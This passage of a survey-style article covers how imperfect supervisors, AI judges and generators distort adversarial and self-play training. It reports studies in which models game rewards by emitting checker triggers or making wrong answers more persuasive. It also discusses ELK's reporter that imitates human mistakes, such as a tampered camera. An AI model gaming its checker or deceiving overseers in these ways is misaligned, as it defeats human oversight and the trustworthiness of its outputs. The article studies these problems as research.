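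Both judges handled ill-posed problems badly. GPT-5 responded that 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with a picture could not be solved without it, and the auditors confirmed that the necessary information was missing. GPT-5 mini still marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, because the replies did not match the answer key. In training, either judge would have rewarded a lucky guess over an accurate statement that the problem was incomplete.

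### Mistakes that models share

A panel of AI judges, like a panel of people, can share a misconception. Voting among attempts by one model is more prone to this, because every attempt comes from the same training. Wei, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a shared error can win a clear majority and pass their stricter filter.

An experiment with R-Zero suggests that it also matters how closely the questioner and solver are related. Normally they start as copies of the same model and then train separately. When Huang, Yu and colleagues used one model for both jobs, its labels were less accurate in every round. Accuracy fell from 63% to 33% by the third round, compared with 71% to 49% for separate models. The single model's mathematics score peaked after one round. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. Learning two jobs at once may also have made the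 model worse at both, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

Models from different companies share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A panel of the best available AI judges may therefore provide much less independent checking than the number of judges suggests.

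### A game with a reliable referee

In the board game Go, by contrast, the rules determine the winner even when the players misjudge the position. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learns partly from the results of games against itself. It also learns to imitate the moves its own search recommends. The search is a supervisor that can be wrong, while the game results correctly identify the winner.

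Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it did not play Go well in general. Its most effective strategy led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo's search misjudged the danger until it was too late to escape, but the final score still recorded a loss. Unlike R-Zero's vote, the score could not repeat KataGo's own error. However, it showed only which program had won, so the training process still had to identify which moves caused the loss.

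The weakness was hard to remove even though the results were accurate. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defense in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The researchers also tested two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with new variations on the same surrounding strategy.

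## What does a model learn from wrong labels?

KataGo's training at least recorded its losses correctly. When labels are wrong, the damage depends more on whether the model can predict which ones are wrong than on how many there are.

### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Suppose a model learns to classify software patches as correct or faulty from a reviewer's yes/no verdicts, and each verdict has the same probability *n* of being wrong, whatever the patch. If the model's true error rate is *e*, it disagrees with the label when it is wrong and the label is right, or the other way around. Its measured error is therefore

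*e*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *e*)*n* = *n* + (1 − 2*n*)*e*.

With *n* at 20%, a model that misjudges 10% of patches appears to misjudge 26%, and a perfect model appears to misjudge 20%. Both figures are too high, but the perfect model still ranks first. As long as *n* is below one half, the model that best fits the labels is also the most accurate, although telling two models apart takes more data because the gap between their apparent error rates is only 1 − 2*n* times the true gap. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the least accurate model fits them best.

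If the error rate depends on the case, the label for case *x* is correct with probability 1 − *n*(*x*), where *n*(*x*) is the error rate on that case. Wherever *n*(*x*) exceeds one half, the best prediction of the label is the wrong answer, and more data from the same reviewer only makes the model more likely to learn that answer.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that if the noise depends only on the case, a method that, given enough data, finds the best classifier for the noisy labels also finds the best one for clean labels. But such results hold only if the labels are informative everywhere. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) assumes that the labels' error rates on true positives and true negatives add up to less than one for every input, so agreement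 with the true labels on average is not enough. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, showed that without extra assumptions, excess error proportional to the average noise rate remains in the worst case. Removing it requires clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

An average error rate doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. Suppose the reviewer misjudges 500 of 10,000 patches. If the errors are random, a perfectly accurate model matches 95% of the labels, and no model can do better on average on new ones. But if all 500 are patches for rare timing faults, which the reviewer always approves because a few test runs never trigger the fault, a model can match every label by learning to approve them too.

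Adversarial search makes both kinds of error worse. The generator drifts toward the reviewer's repeated mistakes, so cases where *n*(*x*) is close to one can grow from a share of the training data too small to affect the model much to a large share.

Random mistakes can become the majority of labels too, if the developer trains mainly on failures. In the earlier example of 10,000 scenarios, the supervisor was to blame for 84% of the 590 apparent failures. Only 5% of the labels are wrong when every scenario counts equally. Counting each failure 25 times, to focus training on the model's weaknesses, would raise that share to 51%.

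### Errors in a reward

In reinforcement learning, the supervisor scores the model's own attempts, so the model also influences which errors the supervisor makes. Let *p* be the false positive rate, *q* the share of correct attempts that the supervisor rejects, and *c* the model's chance of being correct. If an approved attempt earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the expected reward is

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*c* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*c*.

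Common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. A fixed *p* raises every attempt's expected reward equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. The factor 1 − *p* − *q* remains, which statisticians call Youden's index. It shrinks as errors increase, reaches zero when the supervisor approves right and wrong attempts equally often, and turns negative when the supervisor approves wrong ones more often.

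That assumes *p* and *q* stay fixed. Suppose the coding assistant repairs 30% of bugs correctly, and its reviewer approves 10% of faulty patches and rejects 20% of correct ones:

| What changes | *p* | *c* | Expected reward | 1 − *p* − *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| More patches are correct | 10% | 40% | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| Faulty patches look more convincing | 40% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.4 |
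| They look as good as correct ones | 80% | 30% | 0.80 | 0 |
| They look better than correct ones | 90% | 30% | 0.87 | −0.1 |

Raising accuracy by ten points adds 0.07 to the reward at the starting point, 0.04 when *p* is 40%, and nothing when *p* is 80%. At 90%, the assistant would earn slightly more reward by becoming less accurate. So an assistant that finds a way to raise *p* also weakens its incentive to become more accurate.

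A one-point increase in *p* adds 1 − *c* points of reward, while a one-point increase in accuracy adds 1 − *p* − *q*. Persuasion therefore adds more reward per point than accuracy whenever *c* is less than *p* + *q*. Adversarial scenarios are likely to meet this condition, because the generator selects them for a low *c* and the supervisor makes more mistakes on them. Whether the model becomes more persuasive or more accurate depends on what it can learn most easily. In Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, the false positive rate rose while accuracy barely changed.

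### Training with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the formula on Python problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 problems with eight attempts at each, and flipped the test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt. These are the averages of five runs after two passes through the training set:

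| *p* | *q* | 1 − *p* − *q* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning reversed direction where the formula predicts. False positives also did more harm than false negatives when the factor was the same. Rad and colleagues predict that, while the factor is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not the final accuracy, though their runs were too short to confirm this. Under their theory, a model also cannot learn from a problem it never solves, however good the supervisor, because there is no correct attempt to reinforce.

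Random errors in training labels can do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems. With some probability, they reversed every test result for all the attempts at a problem. Scores on 90 other problems stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without reversals when that probability was 20% or less, fell by two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. Because there were so few runs, the data are also compatible with a loss of nearly three points at 20%.

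Reversing every verdict in a group reverses the sign of its training signal, so if a fraction *n* of groups is reversed, the average signal is 1 − 2*n* times the correct one. Reversing verdicts on individual attempts did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of 10%. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so an attempt at a problem misjudged on one pass was usually judged correctly on the next. They point out that this does not represent a supervisor who keeps making the same mistakes. When they replaced the tests with an AI judge, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

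Other models tolerate fewer wrong labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though part of this loss may have come from the training setup.

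### Errors a model can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with repeatable ones. The researchers trained two models to add and subtract long decimals. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90%. They then introduced one error at a time into the checker.

Moderate random errors slowed learning but left final accuracy about the same. The effect of a checker that approved any answer containing a chosen word depended heavily on the word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its replies with it and still did mostly sound arithmetic, so accuracy improved but leveled off too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

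Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers with the trigger were better or worse than average before training. If a common trigger accompanied bad answers, rewarding the trigger taught the model to give more bad answers. Rare triggers that accompanied bad answers tended to disappear before they could do harm.

The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the outcome. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps and progress stalled. The researchers then removed half of this range, so the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because it pushed them to err in one direction.

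False negatives did less lasting damage. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it approved almost nothing. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic. But if a supervisor rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't earn a reward there and learns nothing about that subject.

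These errors were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar results with real AI judges. One judge tended to approve replies that opened like a chain of reasoning, and the model trained with it came to output the words "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty replies.

False positives do not always lead to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests too weak to reject some wrong solutions that look like honest attempts. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems, and that the number of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. Presumably the gaps varied from problem to problem, so the model had no general trick to learn. A generator that kept producing scenarios with the same gap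 would give the model such a trick to learn.

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct checker on one step in ten mostly restored the runs that had leveled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

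The wrong labels in self-play come from the model itself, which makes them particularly easy to learn. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested an extreme case in which every answer key was a wrong answer that the same model had produced earlier. The answers came from the dataset of an earlier study, which had concluded that models could learn well from incorrect answers. But at least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, for instance because a problem had several solutions and the official key listed only one.

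After removing those, Zhu and Kang trained on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics tests than after training on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, because it already tended to give the answers in the incorrect keys. A developer watching the reward would have thought training was going unusually well.

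The damage grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Given several attempts at each problem, the model also solved fewer than before training, so it had lost some correct approaches as well as failing to gain new ones. A method designed to correct for noise did not help, even when the researchers supplied the true error rate, because it assumes that errors are unrelated to the question.

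Zhu and Kang found similar effects with ordinary human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. This matches the gain Li and colleagues saw when they repaired invalid questions from self-play.

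Much of this evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. One Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points on a popular benchmark after training on random rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model could complete more than half of the benchmark's problems when given the first 60% of the text, which suggests they were in its training data. An experiment that tests a model on problems from its training data can make bad labels look harmless.

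Most of these experiments also held the problems' difficulty fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that had no answer key and rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest. On those hard problems, a false positive rate above 51% would make 1 − *p* − *q* negative. A generator that looks for hard problems could therefore reverse the training signal even if the supervisor stayed the same.

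### Learning to predict the supervisor

A model that copies a supervisor's mistakes might still contain the information needed to avoid them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines whether training can bring out that information. Its example is an imagined AI system that operates a vault containing a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system chooses plans whose forecast video looks good to people. Some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

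To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers therefore add a second part, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People watch videos and supply the answers used to train the reporter.

The reporter could fit these answers in two ways. A "direct translator" would convert the predictor's internal representation of events into human terms. A "human simulator" would predict what a person would conclude from the video. If people are always right, both give the same answers. But if a stolen diamond still looks safe on camera, people label it safe, and only the simulator matches that label. If 100 of 10,000 labels are mistakes of this kind, the simulator can reach 100% agreement with the labels and the translator only 99%, so training favors the simulator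 because it repeats people's mistakes.

This advantage exists only when the mistakes are predictable. If the 100 errors were random slips, a simulator could not predict them and would do no better than the translator. Adversarial training strengthens the argument because it collects predictable mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues begin by proposing to train only on questions that people can answer with confidence. This removes the reward for copying mistakes, but the translator and the simulator then fit the training data equally well, so the labels don't determine which one the reporter will become on harder questions.

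Another response is to favor simpler reporters, on the assumption that imitating a person's reasoning should be complicated, but Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only rough totals and think in terms of moving objects. A translator must store each object's exact pattern of cells, while a simulator needs only people's rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly than the patterns as objects get larger. For large enough objects, the simulator is simpler. It can also be faster, so a penalty on computing time could fail too.

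Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a different approach, used in many contest entries, that rewards reporters for being sensitive to what is actually happening. If two situations produce identical video, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, where the camera has been hacked, a simulator has to give the same answer in both, while a translator can tell them apart. Sensitivity alone does not guarantee honesty, though, since a reporter could vary its answers according to some irrelevant difference between the two situations.

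Christiano and colleagues are looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples only have to be possible. They don't show that an ordinary neural network would become a human simulator, and strong models trained on a weak supervisor's labels can end up more accurate than the supervisor. The argument about mistakes is harder to dismiss, because a simulator fits mistaken labels better than a model that answers correctly. How far a real model moves toward simulating the human depends on how common the mistakes are and how easily it can learn their pattern.

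### New pictures with old labels

In image classification, a training label can be wrong because the supervisor doesn't review it after the picture is altered. Developers often train classifiers on pictures that an adversary has altered slightly, and give each one the label of the original. They assume that a small enough alteration cannot change what the picture shows.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They turned one 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also altered digits without changing any pixel by more than 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a limit that other researchers had used for training. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and original digits. At least 70% of the people who saw a digit agreed on a new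 label for 37% of the digits altered by a program and 88% of those that one of the researchers altered by hand.

One classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change within this limit could alter its correct answer. On the program's pictures, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even for changes that turned the picture into a different digit.

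Adversarial training caused this insensitivity. On pictures altered by up to 0.3 that people then labeled differently, an ordinary classifier agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while one adversarially trained with the same limit never did. The larger the changes a classifier learned to ignore, the less often it agreed with people. Even classifiers trained with limits below 0.1 did worse on these pictures than ordinary ones. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training reduced the problem, but classifiers trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary one.

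The standard test set did not reveal the damage because few of its digits lie so close to another digit. A stricter limit on the adversary would avoid some wrong labels, but the right limit differs from picture to picture. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

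## Can the generator be kept to scenarios that have a known answer?

Limiting how far an adversary may alter a picture works only if developers know how much alteration changes the right label. They can instead restrict the generator to scenarios with a known answer, or at least with evidence that one exists. This keeps some bad labels out of training, but it also excludes scenarios that have a right answer but no evidence of one.

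### Rewarding regret instead of failure

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) generalized this problem. In unsupervised environment design, a developer provides a simulator but leaves some settings open, such as wall positions in a maze. A generator fills in those settings to produce complete environments, usually called levels, that suit the agent's current ability.

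The levels it produces depend on how it earns its reward. Suppose it can choose among three, with scores between 0 and 1:

| Level | Agent's score | Best possible score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A generator rewarded for lowering the agent's score will pick an impossible level, such as a maze with its goal walled in. The agent learns nothing from it because every route scores 0. If the generator is instead rewarded for the agent's regret, it will pick a hard level where the agent has the most room to improve.

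Both rewards correspond to older rules for making decisions when nobody knows the probabilities. The maximin rule selects the policy with the best worst-case score. If the set contains an impossible level, every policy has a worst score of 0, so the rule ranks them all equally. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest shortfall from the best achievable score is smallest. Dennis and colleagues proved that, when rewards clearly separate success from failure and some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, minimax regret will select such a policy.

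Measuring regret requires the best possible score, which developers rarely know. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates regret with a second agent, the comparison agent. Both agents attempt each level several times, and the estimate is the comparison agent's best score minus the trained agent's average. The generator and the comparison agent both receive this difference as their reward, while the trained agent receives its negative. If the score includes a bonus for speed, the generator gets the most reward from the easiest level that only the comparison agent can solve, so difficulty tends to rise gradually.

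Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people, with ten trials for each of five training runs. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and another difficult maze in 18%. Agents trained against a generator that minimized their score solved the labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved the other maze, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. In a second experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the score-minimizing adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

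### The comparison agent's blind spot

PAIRED's estimate equals the true regret only if the comparison agent plays each level as well as possible. Dennis and colleagues assume this when they define the estimate, but in practice the comparison agent is still learning alongside the trained one. Suppose the example had a fourth level, a long maze where the best possible score is 0.9 but both agents score 0. Its true regret would be 0.9, the highest in the set, but its estimated regret would be 0, the same as for the impossible maze. The generator would therefore get no reward for building it.

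The comparison agent therefore limits training much as the supervisor did, but in a different way. Its score stands in for the right answer, and where the agent is weak, the generator leaves levels out of training instead of adding them with wrong labels. A missing level usually does less harm than a wrong label, but it is harder to notice because no log records the levels that the generator never built.

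The bug-planting system of Liang and colleagues gives an idea of how large this blind spot can be. Its generator earns a reward only for bugs on which a teacher model has an advantage over the student. This means either that the student fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds on at least two, or that the student succeeds sometimes and the teacher more often. Of the 47 bugs that the student never fixed in their preliminary test, the teacher fixed 9 at least twice. The other 38 would earn the generator no reward under this rule, although all of them had a working repair.

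The method allows using several teachers and taking the best result for each bug. This would shrink the blind spot to bugs that none of them can reliably fix. Even with one teacher, the selection seems worthwhile despite the blind spot. The student's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, compared with 29.9% for a version that used the teacher's demonstrations but ignored the gap when choosing bugs and rewarding the generator.

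A comparison agent can also make easy levels look too valuable. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, used PAIRED to train agents to drive on generated race tracks. The comparison agent got ahead early and stayed ahead. It outscored the trained agent even on simple tracks, so the generator kept earning rewards for them, and the tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps. After 5 million, the trained agent still could not drive simple round tracks that the comparison agent drove easily, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

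Mediratta and colleagues also found that the generator often settled on a narrow range of designs, perhaps because it had to set more than 169 parameters in a maze before receiving any reward. PAIRED matched or beat the leading alternatives after they changed it to encourage more varied designs and to have the trained agent imitate the comparison agent. Imitation means the trained agent learns from the comparison agent as well as being measured against it, so the comparison agent's mistakes can enter the training data directly.

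### When the gap never closes

Exact regret can also mislead a generator, because regret can be high even when the agent has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. Reaching the goal earns 1, and choosing the wrong end earns −1. An agent that guesses will average 0, while the best policy for each maze would score 1. The regret is therefore 1, and training cannot reduce it.

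Suppose the simulator can also produce ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. Their regret cannot exceed 0.9, so a generator that maximizes regret ends up producing only the two T-mazes, each half the time. The agent stops improving even though it could still learn to solve the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Their remedy starts with a policy that minimizes the worst regret. It fixes that policy's behavior in every situation that can arise in the levels already chosen, then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels. Repeating this step eventually reaches the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues proved that each repetition preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never increases the worst regret among the levels not yet chosen. Their algorithm did much better than standard regret methods in environments with high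 irreducible regret. However, the theory assumes access to the best policy for each level, and repeating the step until every level is covered is infeasible in practice.

Language models can face similar problems. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that required a function name missing from the problem description. If a comparison model had memorized that name, it would pass while the model in training failed, and a regret-based generator would rate the badly specified problem as useful for training. Selecting for regret excludes scenarios that nobody can solve, but not those that require information the model in training has no fair way to obtain.

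### Goals that arrive with a solution

Developers can make the generator solve each scenario first, so they don't have to estimate whether it is solvable. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) did this with two simulated robots, Alice and Bob, in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*. Alice moves objects around a table for a fixed number of steps, and the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Bob has an identical arm and starts from the same initial arrangement, so Alice's movements show that the goal is reachable. If Bob fails, Alice earns 5 points and Bob trains on Alice's movements as a demonstration.

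Bob failed every test task without these demonstrations, but with them learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks despite having no direct training on the test tasks. Other agents trained directly on those tasks, using carefully designed sequences of increasing difficulty, but none learned to pick up or stack blocks.

Alice's movements show that a goal is reachable, but they may be a poor way to reach it. Alice might knock a block into place by accident, for example. Plappert and colleagues therefore used a demonstration only when Bob had failed, and training became noticeably less stable on the flipping task when they removed this restriction. The method also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same starting arrangement. (The person who disturbed the fruit-sorting robot's operator, by contrast, never had to show that anyone could recover.)

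A more basic limit is that Alice can only set goals it can reach, so a skill that neither robot happens to discover will never enter training. At the end of training, Bob still struggled with rolling balls and with stacking more than three blocks, though the experiments don't show whether Alice failed to propose such goals or Bob failed to learn from them.

Planting bugs avoids this limit, because breaking a program is much easier than repairing it. The generator can delete code that it could not have written, and restoring that code is still a valid repair. But this guarantee covers only what the tests check. Wei and colleagues gave their coding assistant tests instead of a written bug report, partly because they had no reliable automatic way to judge the quality of free-form text. The assistant still improved on benchmarks with written reports, so its learning generalized despite this restriction.

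### Answers from running a program

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) had a language model write short programs and used a Python interpreter to supply the answers. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one returns 7 when the input is 3. The model may have to predict that output, find an input that produces 7, or reconstruct the program from several input-output pairs.

Before accepting a task, the system checks that the task's program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output twice. The model gets a higher reward for proposing tasks it rarely solves, but no reward for tasks it always or never solves. Training on these tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier comparable model, which had trained on human-written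 problems.

Running the program gives a reliable label for predicted outputs and proposed inputs, even if the model doesn't understand what it has written. Labels are less reliable when the task is to reconstruct a program from examples, because infinitely many programs can fit the same examples. The model adds a written hint to narrow the choice, but the system places no requirements on the hint, so a vague one could leave several reasonable answers. The repeat run is also a weak test for randomness, since a program that gives a different result one time in a hundred would pass it about 98% of the time.

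An interpreter also can't judge an essay, a piece of advice or the acceptability of the model's reasoning. In one experiment with a Llama model, Zhao and colleagues found occasional passages of the model's reasoning concerning, and recommended further work on safety. The reward for correct outputs would not discourage such passages. Wei and colleagues illustrate another limitation by imagining a person who can interact only with Python. That person could master the language but not learn the much larger body of knowledge in real software projects.

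### Answers from documents

Documents can provide answers on a much wider range of subjects. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) give a model an answer, such as a person's name, and have it search Wikipedia for facts to build a difficult question from. A copy of the model then tries to answer the question using the documents the search found. If it succeeds, they train the model on the question, and this time it must find the answer through its own searches.

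Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2 on three sets of general questions. Training raised the average to 49.5 without this check and to 60.0 with the check's final version.

A generator can exploit a weakness in the check. If the search finds five biographies, the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?" has a clear answer only within those documents. Lu and colleagues therefore mixed in four unrelated documents, which made such questions less likely to pass the check and improved the results further. When they added seven, the extra confusion outweighed the benefit.

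Even so, a question can pass for the wrong reason. Lu and colleagues describe the question "Temptations singer", whose intended answer was Otis Williams. The group has had many singers, but the documents featured Williams. When the model later searched on its own, it found several members and gave a different answer. Unrelated documents would rarely expose this ambiguity, because they are unlikely to mention the group's other singers. The check can also discard a good question if the model misreads the evidence, so the model's reading ability limits which questions it can learn from.

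*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a passage to the model that writes the questions and hides it from the model that answers them. The writer takes its stated answer from the passage and gets the highest reward when the other model is right half the time. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.9 in tests, compared with 35.8 before training, 40.7 with Absolute Zero and 39.5 with R-Zero, which uses majority votes as labels. In a separate comparison, removing the source documents lowered the score from 43.9 to 40.7.

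But a reliable passage does not guarantee a reliable question. SPICE counts a question as valid if it has the right format and a program can parse it. One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun, 149,600,000 km. The question writer invented a planet whose moon is the same size as ours, orbits 374,000 km away and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. It asked for the distance to the star and gave the figure from the passage as the answer, which is correct to within 0.1%.

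Suppose the writer had put the moon 187,000 km away. The correct distance would then have been about 74,800,000 km, which was one of the other options. The answer from the passage would have been wrong, and the format check would not have caught it. The question would earn almost no reward if the other model never chose that wrong answer, but the maximum if it chose it half the time. Documents can also contain errors, and they don't contain answers to questions that nobody has settled.

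Taking answers from documents is not clearly better than using a small amount of human guidance. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* still labels generated questions by majority vote, but also trains on up to 5% of a large set of human-labeled questions. On nine benchmarks, its method scored slightly below SPICE with a 4-billion-parameter model (50.7 vs. 51.4) and slightly above it with an 8-billion-parameter model (56.7 vs. 55.4). The SPICE scores were taken from the SPICE paper, so small differences in setup could account for either result.

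### Discarding disputed examples

Developers can also leave the generator unrestricted and discard the examples whose labels people can't agree on. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial NLI*, where people wrote statements to fool a language model. Each writer saw a passage and had to write a statement that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. If the model's label differed from the writer's, two other people labeled the statement, and a third settled any disagreement between them. The researchers discarded statements that still had no agreed label.

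The model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of statements, but the other labelers confirmed a mistake on only 9.5%. Nearly half the apparent failures were therefore not confirmed when checked, as with many of Redwood's handwritten snippets. Without the extra labels, many of these examples would have trained the model to change a reasonable answer.

The cost falls mainly on hard cases. Suppose three reviewers independently give yes/no verdicts, and a developer keeps only the cases on which all three agree. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time on ordinary cases and 60% of the time on hard ones, the results are as follows:

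| Type of case | Share kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 28% | 23% |

A majority vote would have kept all the hard cases, with 35% of their labels wrong. Requiring unanimity would have lowered the error rate to 23% but removed 72% of the hard cases, which the developer most needed. Shared misconceptions among reviewers would make this tradeoff worse. As with a split vote in self-play, the developer can't tell from reviewers' disagreement whether a statement is ambiguous or just difficult.

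Discarding ambiguous statements is usually sensible, but discarding difficult ones leaves the model untrained on cases it may still meet after release, and removing them from the test set as well hides the gap. Adversarial NLI built its test sets only from confirmed examples, so a good score on them is little evidence of how well a model handles disputed ones.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

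Driving simulators need a filter too, because an adversary that controls the other cars can always force a crash. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) adjust the other cars' paths until the driving program under test crashes. A second search then looks for a path that the program could have taken to avoid the crash. Finding one proves that the crash was avoidable. If the search finds none, the researchers discard the scenario, although a stronger search might have found one.

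Regulators have to decide which crashes an automated car should be able to avoid. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping systems, and its guidance includes a model of a competent and careful human driver. When another car begins to cut in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking force then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its maximum, 0.774 times the force of gravity.

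By these figures, the reference driver needs a gap of about 21 meters to avoid a crash when the other car is traveling 10 meters per second more slowly. A crash from 25 meters would therefore count as preventable, and one from 15 meters would not. But a computer that began braking after 0.2 seconds, with the same brakes, would need only about 11.5 meters, so it could avoid the crash from 15 meters. A developer who removed every scenario in which the reference driver would crash would also remove some that the car could learn to handle.

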